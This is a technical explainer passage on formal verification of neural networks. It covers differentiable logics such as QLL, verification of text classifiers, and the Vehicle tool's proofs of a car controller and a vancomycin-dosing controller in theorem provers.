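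Ślusarz and colleagues wrote that the original proof did not work in their more general setting and left the question open. They contributed a common language for six logics. It includes "for every x" over a continuous range, which earlier logics had left outside the language, and gives this phrase the value of the worst case in the range. "For every x, A and B" should mean the same as "for every x, A, and for every x, B", but only Gödel's logic preserves this. In DL2, if A and B each have a penalty of 1, but at different inputs, the first version gives 1 and the second gives 2.

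In *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the theory in the theorem prover Coq and accepted the impossibility result. They also checked soundness, meaning that any statement the logic values as true is true. STL in this table is Varnai and Dimarogonas's own logic.

| Logic | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
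| Gödel | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no | no |
| Yager | no | yes | no | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | yes, without negation |
| STL | yes | no | yes | yes, without negation |

The machine-checked proofs exposed mistakes in work done on paper. The group had tried to prove Yager's logic sound by analogy with other fuzzy logics, but it is not sound. They also completed Varnai and Dimarogonas's proof that STL has shadow-lifting, which had covered only one of two cases. STL has trouble with negation because it gives "3 = 3" the value 0, which has to count as true, and negation only changes the sign. "Not 3 = 3" therefore also has the value 0 and counts as true. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) extends the Coq work to more connectives and to the logics' rules of proof.

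### Quantitative linear logic

The group's newest logic, quantitative linear logic (QLL), gives up exact idempotence. Any value of 0 or less counts as true, and lower is better. A comparison a ≤ b has the value a − b, and "A and B" has the value

(1/h) log(e^(hA) + e^(hB)),

where h is a "hardness" that the user picks. This is a smooth version of taking the larger of A and B, and approaches it as h grows. "A and A" comes out as A + (log 2)/h, so the error from repeating a condition shrinks as h grows.

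The car example shows how QLL differs from DL2. If the readings stay at 3 and 2 but the network returns −3, the expression is 1 and the requirement holds. DL2 gives a penalty of 0, so the penalty has no effect on training, even though the expression is close to its limit of 1.25. In QLL the upper limit has the value −0.25 and the lower limit −2.25, and with h = 1 the two combine to about −0.12. Training can still reduce this number by moving the expression towards the middle of the allowed range. The slope also helps PGD find the direction from an input that satisfies the requirement to a nearby one that violates it.

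Flinkow and colleagues compared QLL with DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics. They trained each network five times, attacked it with a form of PGD, and verified it with Marabou through Vehicle. For classification robustness on MNIST digits with ε = 0.2, QLL networks passed verification on 46% of the test images, DL2 networks on 10%, and the others on none. For the QLL networks, Marabou timed out on another 30% of the images. The QLL networks classified 96.1% of the unaltered digits correctly, compared with 97.6% for networks trained ordinarily.

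The paper's introduction overstates the results in claiming that QLL does substantially better than its competitors on every constraint tested. STL matched QLL on strong classification robustness, at 93.4% for digits. On a task with photographs of dice, where the network must not report two opposite faces at once, the best STL setting verified 82.4% and the best QLL setting 82.9%. Every logic did poorly on a harder dice property, which requires exactly one face from each opposite pair, and QLL's 14.7% was the best result. QLL had its clearest advantage on a rule that the network must never confuse clothing with footwear. It verified between 87% and 97% of images, depending on h, while DL2 verified 31%.

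The experiments also do not show which property of a logic matters most. Flinkow and colleagues say that the results confirm the value of shadow-lifting, but training with the product logic, which is sound and has shadow-lifting, still produced no verified results on the digits. They admit that they cannot fully explain why QLL works. The networks were tiny because verification is slow. Checking them took almost nine days of computing, more than twice as long as training them.

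### Why the solver must still check

The same experiments show that a good training result can be misleading. Networks trained with Gödel's logic withstood attack on 94.7% of the digits, but Marabou verified none of them. The attack had searched for failures using Gödel's loss, which gives no direction for the search once a requirement holds. When Flinkow and colleagues repeated the attack using QLL's loss, the same networks withstood it on only 0.3% of the digits.

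A low loss does not guarantee that the network satisfies the property for every input in the range. The loss is defined using the largest penalty in the range, but PGD may find a smaller one. Even if PGD always found the largest, the loss would still be an average over the training examples, so it could be low while the network fails badly on a few of them.

Capucci and colleagues have proved a more limited connection between loss and truth. Earlier theorems for DL2 applied only when the loss was exactly 0, which almost never happens in practice. Under the new theorem, any loss ℓ on one fixed input corresponds to a degree of satisfaction of e^(−ℓ), which equals the strength of the best proof of the specification in QLL's proof system. A loss of 0.75 gives a degree of about 0.47, and a loss of 0 gives 1. This justifies reducing the loss even when it won't reach 0.

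But the theorem doesn't cover "for every x" over a continuous range, which robustness and the car's requirement both need. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes this as an open problem for quantitative logics generally. Until somebody solves it, training can make a network more likely to pass verification, but only the solver can show that the network passes.

### Verifying text classifiers

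An engineer can darken a pixel by 1%, but text has no natural equivalent of such a small change. Programs that process text first convert each sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the points near an embedding usually don't correspond to other sentences. A proof about those points may therefore cover no real text except the original.

Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, present a Python library that prepares text data and classifiers for the solvers ERAN and Marabou. *NLP Verification* (2024) develops the approach into a general method (NLP stands for natural language processing). It has four steps:

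1. Write variants of a sentence that keep its meaning, such as misspellings and rewordings.
2. Convert the sentence and its variants into embeddings.
3. Draw the smallest box around them, by taking the lowest and highest value of each number in the embeddings.
4. Ask a solver whether the classifier gives the same answer at every point in the box.

The proof covers only the classifier, because the language model that produces the embeddings is far too large for a solver to verify.

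The main dataset, R-U-A-Robot, collects ways of asking a chatbot whether it is a machine. A classifier that recognises the question lets the operator make sure the chatbot answers honestly, which the law may require. The group later added a set of medical questions, to which a chatbot might respond with harmful advice, and turned both sets into a benchmark called safeNLP for the field's annual solver contest. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), its variants include whole sentences reworded by Vicuna, an open language model. Ladner and colleagues list safeNLP again in 2026 and suggest that verified classifiers could serve as filters for larger language systems.

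Larger boxes contain more of the sentences that users will type later, but they are harder to verify because the classifier is more likely to change its answer somewhere inside. The share of verified boxes is therefore a poor measure by itself, because an engineer can raise it by shrinking the boxes until they contain none of these sentences. *NLP Verification* proposes that researchers also report how many unseen sentences with the right meaning fall inside the verified boxes. It also uses the boxes in training, so that the classifier learns to give one answer throughout each box.

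A more serious objection is that a box may contain sentences with different meanings. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and "Are you a robot?" is at (0.2, 0.5) while "R u a bot?" is at (0.4, 0.9). The box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first number and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. If "Do you own a robot?" is at (0.3, 0.7), it is also in the box. A proof that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label as the first two sentences would then guarantee that it gets this one wrong.

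The group looks for sentences that fall inside verified boxes but have a different meaning, and proposes that researchers report how often this happens alongside accuracy and the share of boxes verified. This is a reasonable check that can expose a bad embedding, but it tests only a sample of sentences, so it has the same weakness that verification was meant to remove. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a sentence's meaning, so no solver can prove that a box contains only sentences that mean the same thing.

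*NLP Verification* calls this mismatch between boxes and meanings an "embedding gap", but it differs from the problem that Vehicle addresses. The car's embedding is a known formula, (x + 4)/8, which Vehicle's compiler can reverse exactly to turn any counterexample back into metres. A sentence embedding cannot be reversed this way. Most points in a box correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample there may be a list of numbers that no user could produce.

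## Proving that the whole system is safe

Marabou's answer to the two queries for the car covers only the network. Whether the car stays on the road also depends on the wind, the sensor and how errors build up over a long drive.

### Splitting the proof

Vehicle's developers write a complete system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it and W is a model of the physical world. Vehicle's compiler handles the conversion between units, so two parts of the safety proof remain. With ψ as the requirement on the controller (the Φ of the embedding gap), they are:

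- ψ(N), which a solver proves for the trained network.
- ∀f: ψ(f) ⇒ W(S(f)) is safe, which a person proves in a theorem prover for any controller f.

The proof about f covers every controller, so it also covers N. An engineer who retrains the network only has to run the solver again. The prover never has to load the network, which would be very difficult. According to Daggitt and colleagues' 2026 paper, earlier attempts to put trained networks inside provers supported only three kinds of operation, while the training library PyTorch has 3,500.

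Most automatic tools for such systems, such as CORA and JuliaReach, use reachability analysis instead. They calculate the set of states that the system could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. This takes much less human work, but the sets are approximate and the errors accumulate, so the tools rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. The car is especially hard for them because its wind can shift by 1 at every step. After n steps the wind can be anywhere between −n and n, so the set of possible states never stops growing. A guarantee that holds at every future moment, called an infinite time horizon guarantee, needs a different kind of argument.

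Vehicle is one of several ways to get such a guarantee. Samuel Teuber and colleagues obtained one for aircraft collision avoidance with KeYmaera X, a prover for systems that mix software and physics, but they joined the solver's result to the rest of the proof by hand. Other researchers train a second network to act as a barrier between safe and unsafe states. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) cites tools that use solvers to check such barriers, so Daggitt and colleagues are too sweeping when they object that the barrier is itself an unverified network.

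### Why the car stays on the road

The car problem comes from a 1990 paper by Robert Boyer, Milton Green and J Strother Moore, who used a hand-written controller. Imandra publishes a worked proof that the original controller never lets the car stray more than 3 units from the centre line. Daggitt and colleagues replaced the controller with a neural network and modelled the car in Agda.

Let d be the car's distance from the centre, v its sideways velocity and w the wind speed, all starting at 0. A prime marks the value after the next step, and each step does four things:

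1. The wind shifts by at most 1, from w to w′.
2. The car moves to d′ = d + v + w′.
3. The sensor returns the reading c = d′ + a, where the error a is at most 0.25 in size. The previous reading was p = d + b, with the same limit on b.
4. The network takes c and p and returns y, and the velocity becomes v′ = v + y.

The theorem is that d always stays between −3 and 3. The natural method is induction, which needs a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. "The car is on the road" is too weak, because a car at 2.9 metres with a high outward velocity is on the road but about to leave it. A condition that works is that d + v + w is between −2 and 2, d is between −3 and 3, and the latest reading is within 0.25 of d. The sum d + v + w is where the car will be next if the wind doesn't change.

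Suppose all these conditions hold now. The next position d′ is d + v + w plus the wind's shift, so its absolute value is below 2 + 1 = 3 and the car is still on the road. Both readings are then between −3.25 and 3.25, so the network's verified property applies, and the absolute value of y + 2c − p is below 1.25.

It remains to show that the new sum, d′ + v′ + w′, is below 2. Since v′ = v + y and v + w′ = d′ − d, the new sum equals y + 2d′ − d. Replacing the positions with the readings gives

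d′ + v′ + w′ = (y + 2c − p) − 2a + b.

The bracket is below 1.25 in size, 2a is at most 0.5 and b is at most 0.25. The total is below 2, so the condition holds again, and it will hold after every later step for the same reason.

Suppose the wind rises from 0 to 1 in the first step. The car moves to 1 metre, and the sensor might read 1.25. The network must then return a value between −3.75 and −1.25. If it returns −2.5, the new sum is 1 − 2.5 + 1 = −0.5. After the next shift in the wind, the car will be between −1.5 and 0.5 metres.

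The proof also shows where the 1.25 in the specification comes from. The road extends 3 metres from its centre, and subtracting up to 1 metre for wind and up to 0.75 for sensor errors leaves 1.25. The published Agda proof is likewise an induction over the sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors, and it relies on the same property of the network.

Daggitt and colleagues call the example a "toy scenario" in their 2025 paper. Time in the model advances in separate steps, and the wind and the car's velocity can grow without limit as long as they nearly cancel out. A real car would also have to avoid obstacles and reach a destination. The road theorem would stay the same for a controller with more goals, but the network would need more inputs, which would make it harder for the solver to verify.

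### Exporting the result to a theorem prover

The person writing this proof needs the solver's result in the prover's own language. Vehicle's *Exporting to Agda* describes two commands. `vehicle verify` runs Marabou and stores the outcome in a folder called the proof cache, and `vehicle export` then writes a file for the prover. For the car, the central lines of the Agda file look roughly like this:

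```
postulate controller : Readings → Tensor ℚ [1]

safe : ∀ x → nearCentre x → cancelsDrift x
safe = checkSpecification ...
```

The word `postulate` introduces the network as a function without a definition. The larger proof can use the function and its property `safe`, but not the network's internals.

Until recently Vehicle exported only to Agda. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues add exports to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and prove the car theorem in all four provers. The main difficulty was that Vehicle's users write every condition as a Boolean, a value that is either true or false. Agda and Rocq separate Booleans, which the prover can compute, from propositions, which need a proof. In "if x ≤ 0 then 0 else 1", the condition must be a Boolean so that the prover can compute which branch to take. "For every x, the network's output is positive" must be a proposition, because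 the prover cannot run the network or test infinitely many inputs.

A user's function may appear in both kinds of place. For example, a specification may define `neg` to mean "not", then apply it to x ≤ 0 inside an "if" and to a statement about every x elsewhere. Vehicle therefore runs its type checker again with the kind of each condition left open. The surrounding code usually determines the kind, and if a function needs both versions, the compiler makes two copies. If a user puts "for every x" inside an "if", the compiler can report an error instead of writing a file that the prover would reject. Machine-learning engineers therefore don't have to learn the distinction. Imandra doesn't need the distinction because all its propositions are executable Booleans.

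Vehicle uses a proof cache because Agda users often recheck their work several times a minute, while a solver may need hours. The cache stores the result with a hash of each network and dataset file, a short code computed from the file's contents. When Agda checks `safe`, it calls Vehicle, which compares the hashes without running Marabou. If somebody has retrained the network since, the hashes differ and the Agda proof fails. The check is optional in Rocq. According to Vehicle's *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, the exported property is an axiom, a statement that the prover accepts without proof, unless the user supplies the cache. Isabelle/HOL and Imandra have no such check, so a proof there would still pass after the network had changed.

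Daggitt and colleagues counted the lines of code that each prover needed:

| | Agda | Rocq | Isabelle/HOL | Imandra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor library in the prover | 192 | 939 | 783 (already existed) | 1,055 |
| Other code in the prover | 204 | 219 | 178 | 684 |
| Haskell code in Vehicle | 772 | 720 | 981 | 862 |
| Checks the proof cache | yes | yes | no | no |

The parts of Vehicle that handle training and verification contain about 60,000 lines of Haskell and 4,000 of Python, so supporting another prover takes comparatively little work. Adding provers is useful because they differ greatly in the mathematics they already contain. Agda has no standard library of real numbers, so the exported file uses fractions, which is safe only if the network doesn't use functions such as tanh. Imandra's standard libraries lack exponentials and logarithms. Rocq has a large library of calculus, so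 the lab used it for a harder example.

### A controller for vancomycin doses

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little may not cure the patient. Sirman and colleagues trained a network to choose each dose based on the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They wanted to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

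They used a standard model that treats the body as a single volume of blood, V_d. A time t after the patient takes a dose D, the concentration from that dose is

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V_d(k_a − k_e)) × (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)),

where k_a measures how fast the body absorbs the drug and k_e how fast it removes it. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the curves for all the doses so far. Sirman and colleagues call this sum an overestimate, but in this model it is exact, because the body removes the drug in proportion to its concentration.

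The safety argument assumes that the time between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak. Whenever the patient takes a new dose, the concentration from all the earlier doses is then already falling. The total can therefore never exceed the concentration at that moment, c, plus the peak of the new dose. This gives the requirement ψ:

c + (peak from the network's dose) ≤ C_safe.

If every dose meets this condition, induction on the number of doses shows that the total never exceeds C_safe. Rocq handles the exponentials and the induction. Marabou checks only a linear condition, because the peak is a constant times the dose once k_a, k_e and V_d are fixed.

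With k_a = 3.5 and k_e = 4.5, the peak comes at t ≈ 0.25. The two exponentials are then about 0.323 and 0.415, and multiplying their difference by −3.5 D/V_d gives a peak of about 0.32 D/V_d. If V_d is 10, C_safe is 30 and the concentration is already 20, the largest safe dose is about 310. Daggitt and colleagues use these rates in their printed verification command, but their exported Rocq file swaps them, which would make the peak about 0.415 D/V_d and the largest safe dose about 241. The two listings probably come from different runs, since the export command normally reads its values from the cache.

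Vehicle cannot calculate the exponentials exactly, so the user supplies a lower and an upper bound for each, and Rocq checks them. If k_a is larger than k_e, the safe choice is the upper bound for e^(−k_e·t) and the lower bound for e^(−k_a·t). If k_a is smaller, the fraction in front is negative, so the safe choice is the opposite. The text of *Vancomycert* swaps these two cases, but the specification is correct.

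The network has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 neurons. Its training data came from a simulation of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a fixed set of rules chose a dose every 12 hours. The developers also trained it on the specification, and Marabou then verified ψ. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. Daggitt and colleagues know of no earlier proof in a general-purpose prover that a neural controller keeps a continuously changing system safe for ever.

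The result concerns only overdosing in a simplified model, and is far from showing that the controller would be good for patients. Nobody has evaluated how well the network treats an infection. ψ sets only an upper limit, so a network that gave almost no drug would also satisfy it. More accurate models of vancomycin divide the body into several compartments. The simplified model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, but doctors give vancomycin through a drip for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it.

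Some gaps are closer to the proof itself:

- **Drug already in the blood.** The theorem allows a starting concentration above zero and uses it to choose the first dose, but then leaves it out of the total. This looks easy to repair, because leftover drug that only decays fits the same argument.
- **Patients whose condition changes.** Marabou checked temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre. A patient can start treatment inside these ranges and leave them later, by getting worse or by recovering, and the network's next dose then has no guarantee.
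- **Different patients.** The Rocq proof works for any positive k_a, k_e and V_d, provided k_a and k_e differ. The solver's result holds only for the values supplied, so a patient with different values needs another run.
- **Tiny doses.** To suit Marabou, the developers required every dose to be strictly positive. At exactly C_safe, any positive dose goes over the limit. They therefore require a dose below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the limit, and count such a dose as zero. A real device would have to round it down in the same way.

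In the June 2026 talk, Daggitt listed two other practical uses of Vehicle, a drone controller and a robustness check on software that detects network intrusions, but gave no results for either. Daggitt also named Schlumberger's research division and Imandra as users. They are the two partners that have sponsored students in the lab.

### What the proofs take on trust

A theorem prover normally checks every step with a small, well-tested core program. In a Vehicle proof, this core does not check the claim about the network. Rocq and Imandra can take the claim as an axiom, Isabelle/HOL takes it as a stated assumption, and Agda relies on Vehicle to confirm that the cached result is valid. If Marabou wrongly reports that no counterexample exists, none of the four provers would detect the error.

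The user also has to trust Vehicle's compiler. Its developers' Agda proofs do not cover the export to provers, which they justify only with a short argument on paper. They consider a mismatch unlikely because Vehicle's language is so small, but an error in their own appendix suggests that this is too optimistic. The Rocq file printed there omits the brackets from the car's rescaling formula, (x + 4)/8, so Rocq would interpret it as x + 4/8. A reading of 2 metres becomes 2.5 instead of 0.75, and the Rocq axiom therefore describes a controller that Marabou never checked. The Agda file has the correct brackets. The mistake is easy to fix, but the prover could not have caught it, because it accepts the axiom as written.

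Rounding is another risk, because deployed networks use only 4 to 32 bits for each number. The car proof has no margin for rounding error, since 1.25, 0.5 and 0.25 add up to exactly 2. An engineer could create a margin by verifying a stricter limit, such as 1.24, but would still have to prove that rounding changes the network's output by less than 0.01. Solvers also round their calculations, which can make their answers wrong.

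The lab's work on proof certificates addresses the need to trust Marabou. As Desmartin explains, a user can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but can't check the answer "no counterexample exists" this way. Marabou can therefore produce a proof of that answer. The proof splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are active, and shows that the inequalities in each case contradict one another. For instance, one of the car's queries requires 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75. If the network's equations in some case imply that the same expression is at least 3, then 3 ≤ 2.75, which is impossible. Finding the right combination of inequalities can take a long search, but checking it takes only arithmetic.

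Marabou's original proof checker was an unverified program. Desmartin set out to write a new checker in Imandra and prove it correct there, and published it with Katz's group and others in 2025. Vehicle doesn't use it yet. Daggitt and colleagues plan to import Marabou's proofs into Imandra through this checker. They also expect that imported proofs could turn Isabelle/HOL's assumption about the network into a theorem. Users would then no longer have to trust Marabou, but they would still have to trust Vehicle's translation and allow for rounding in the deployed network.
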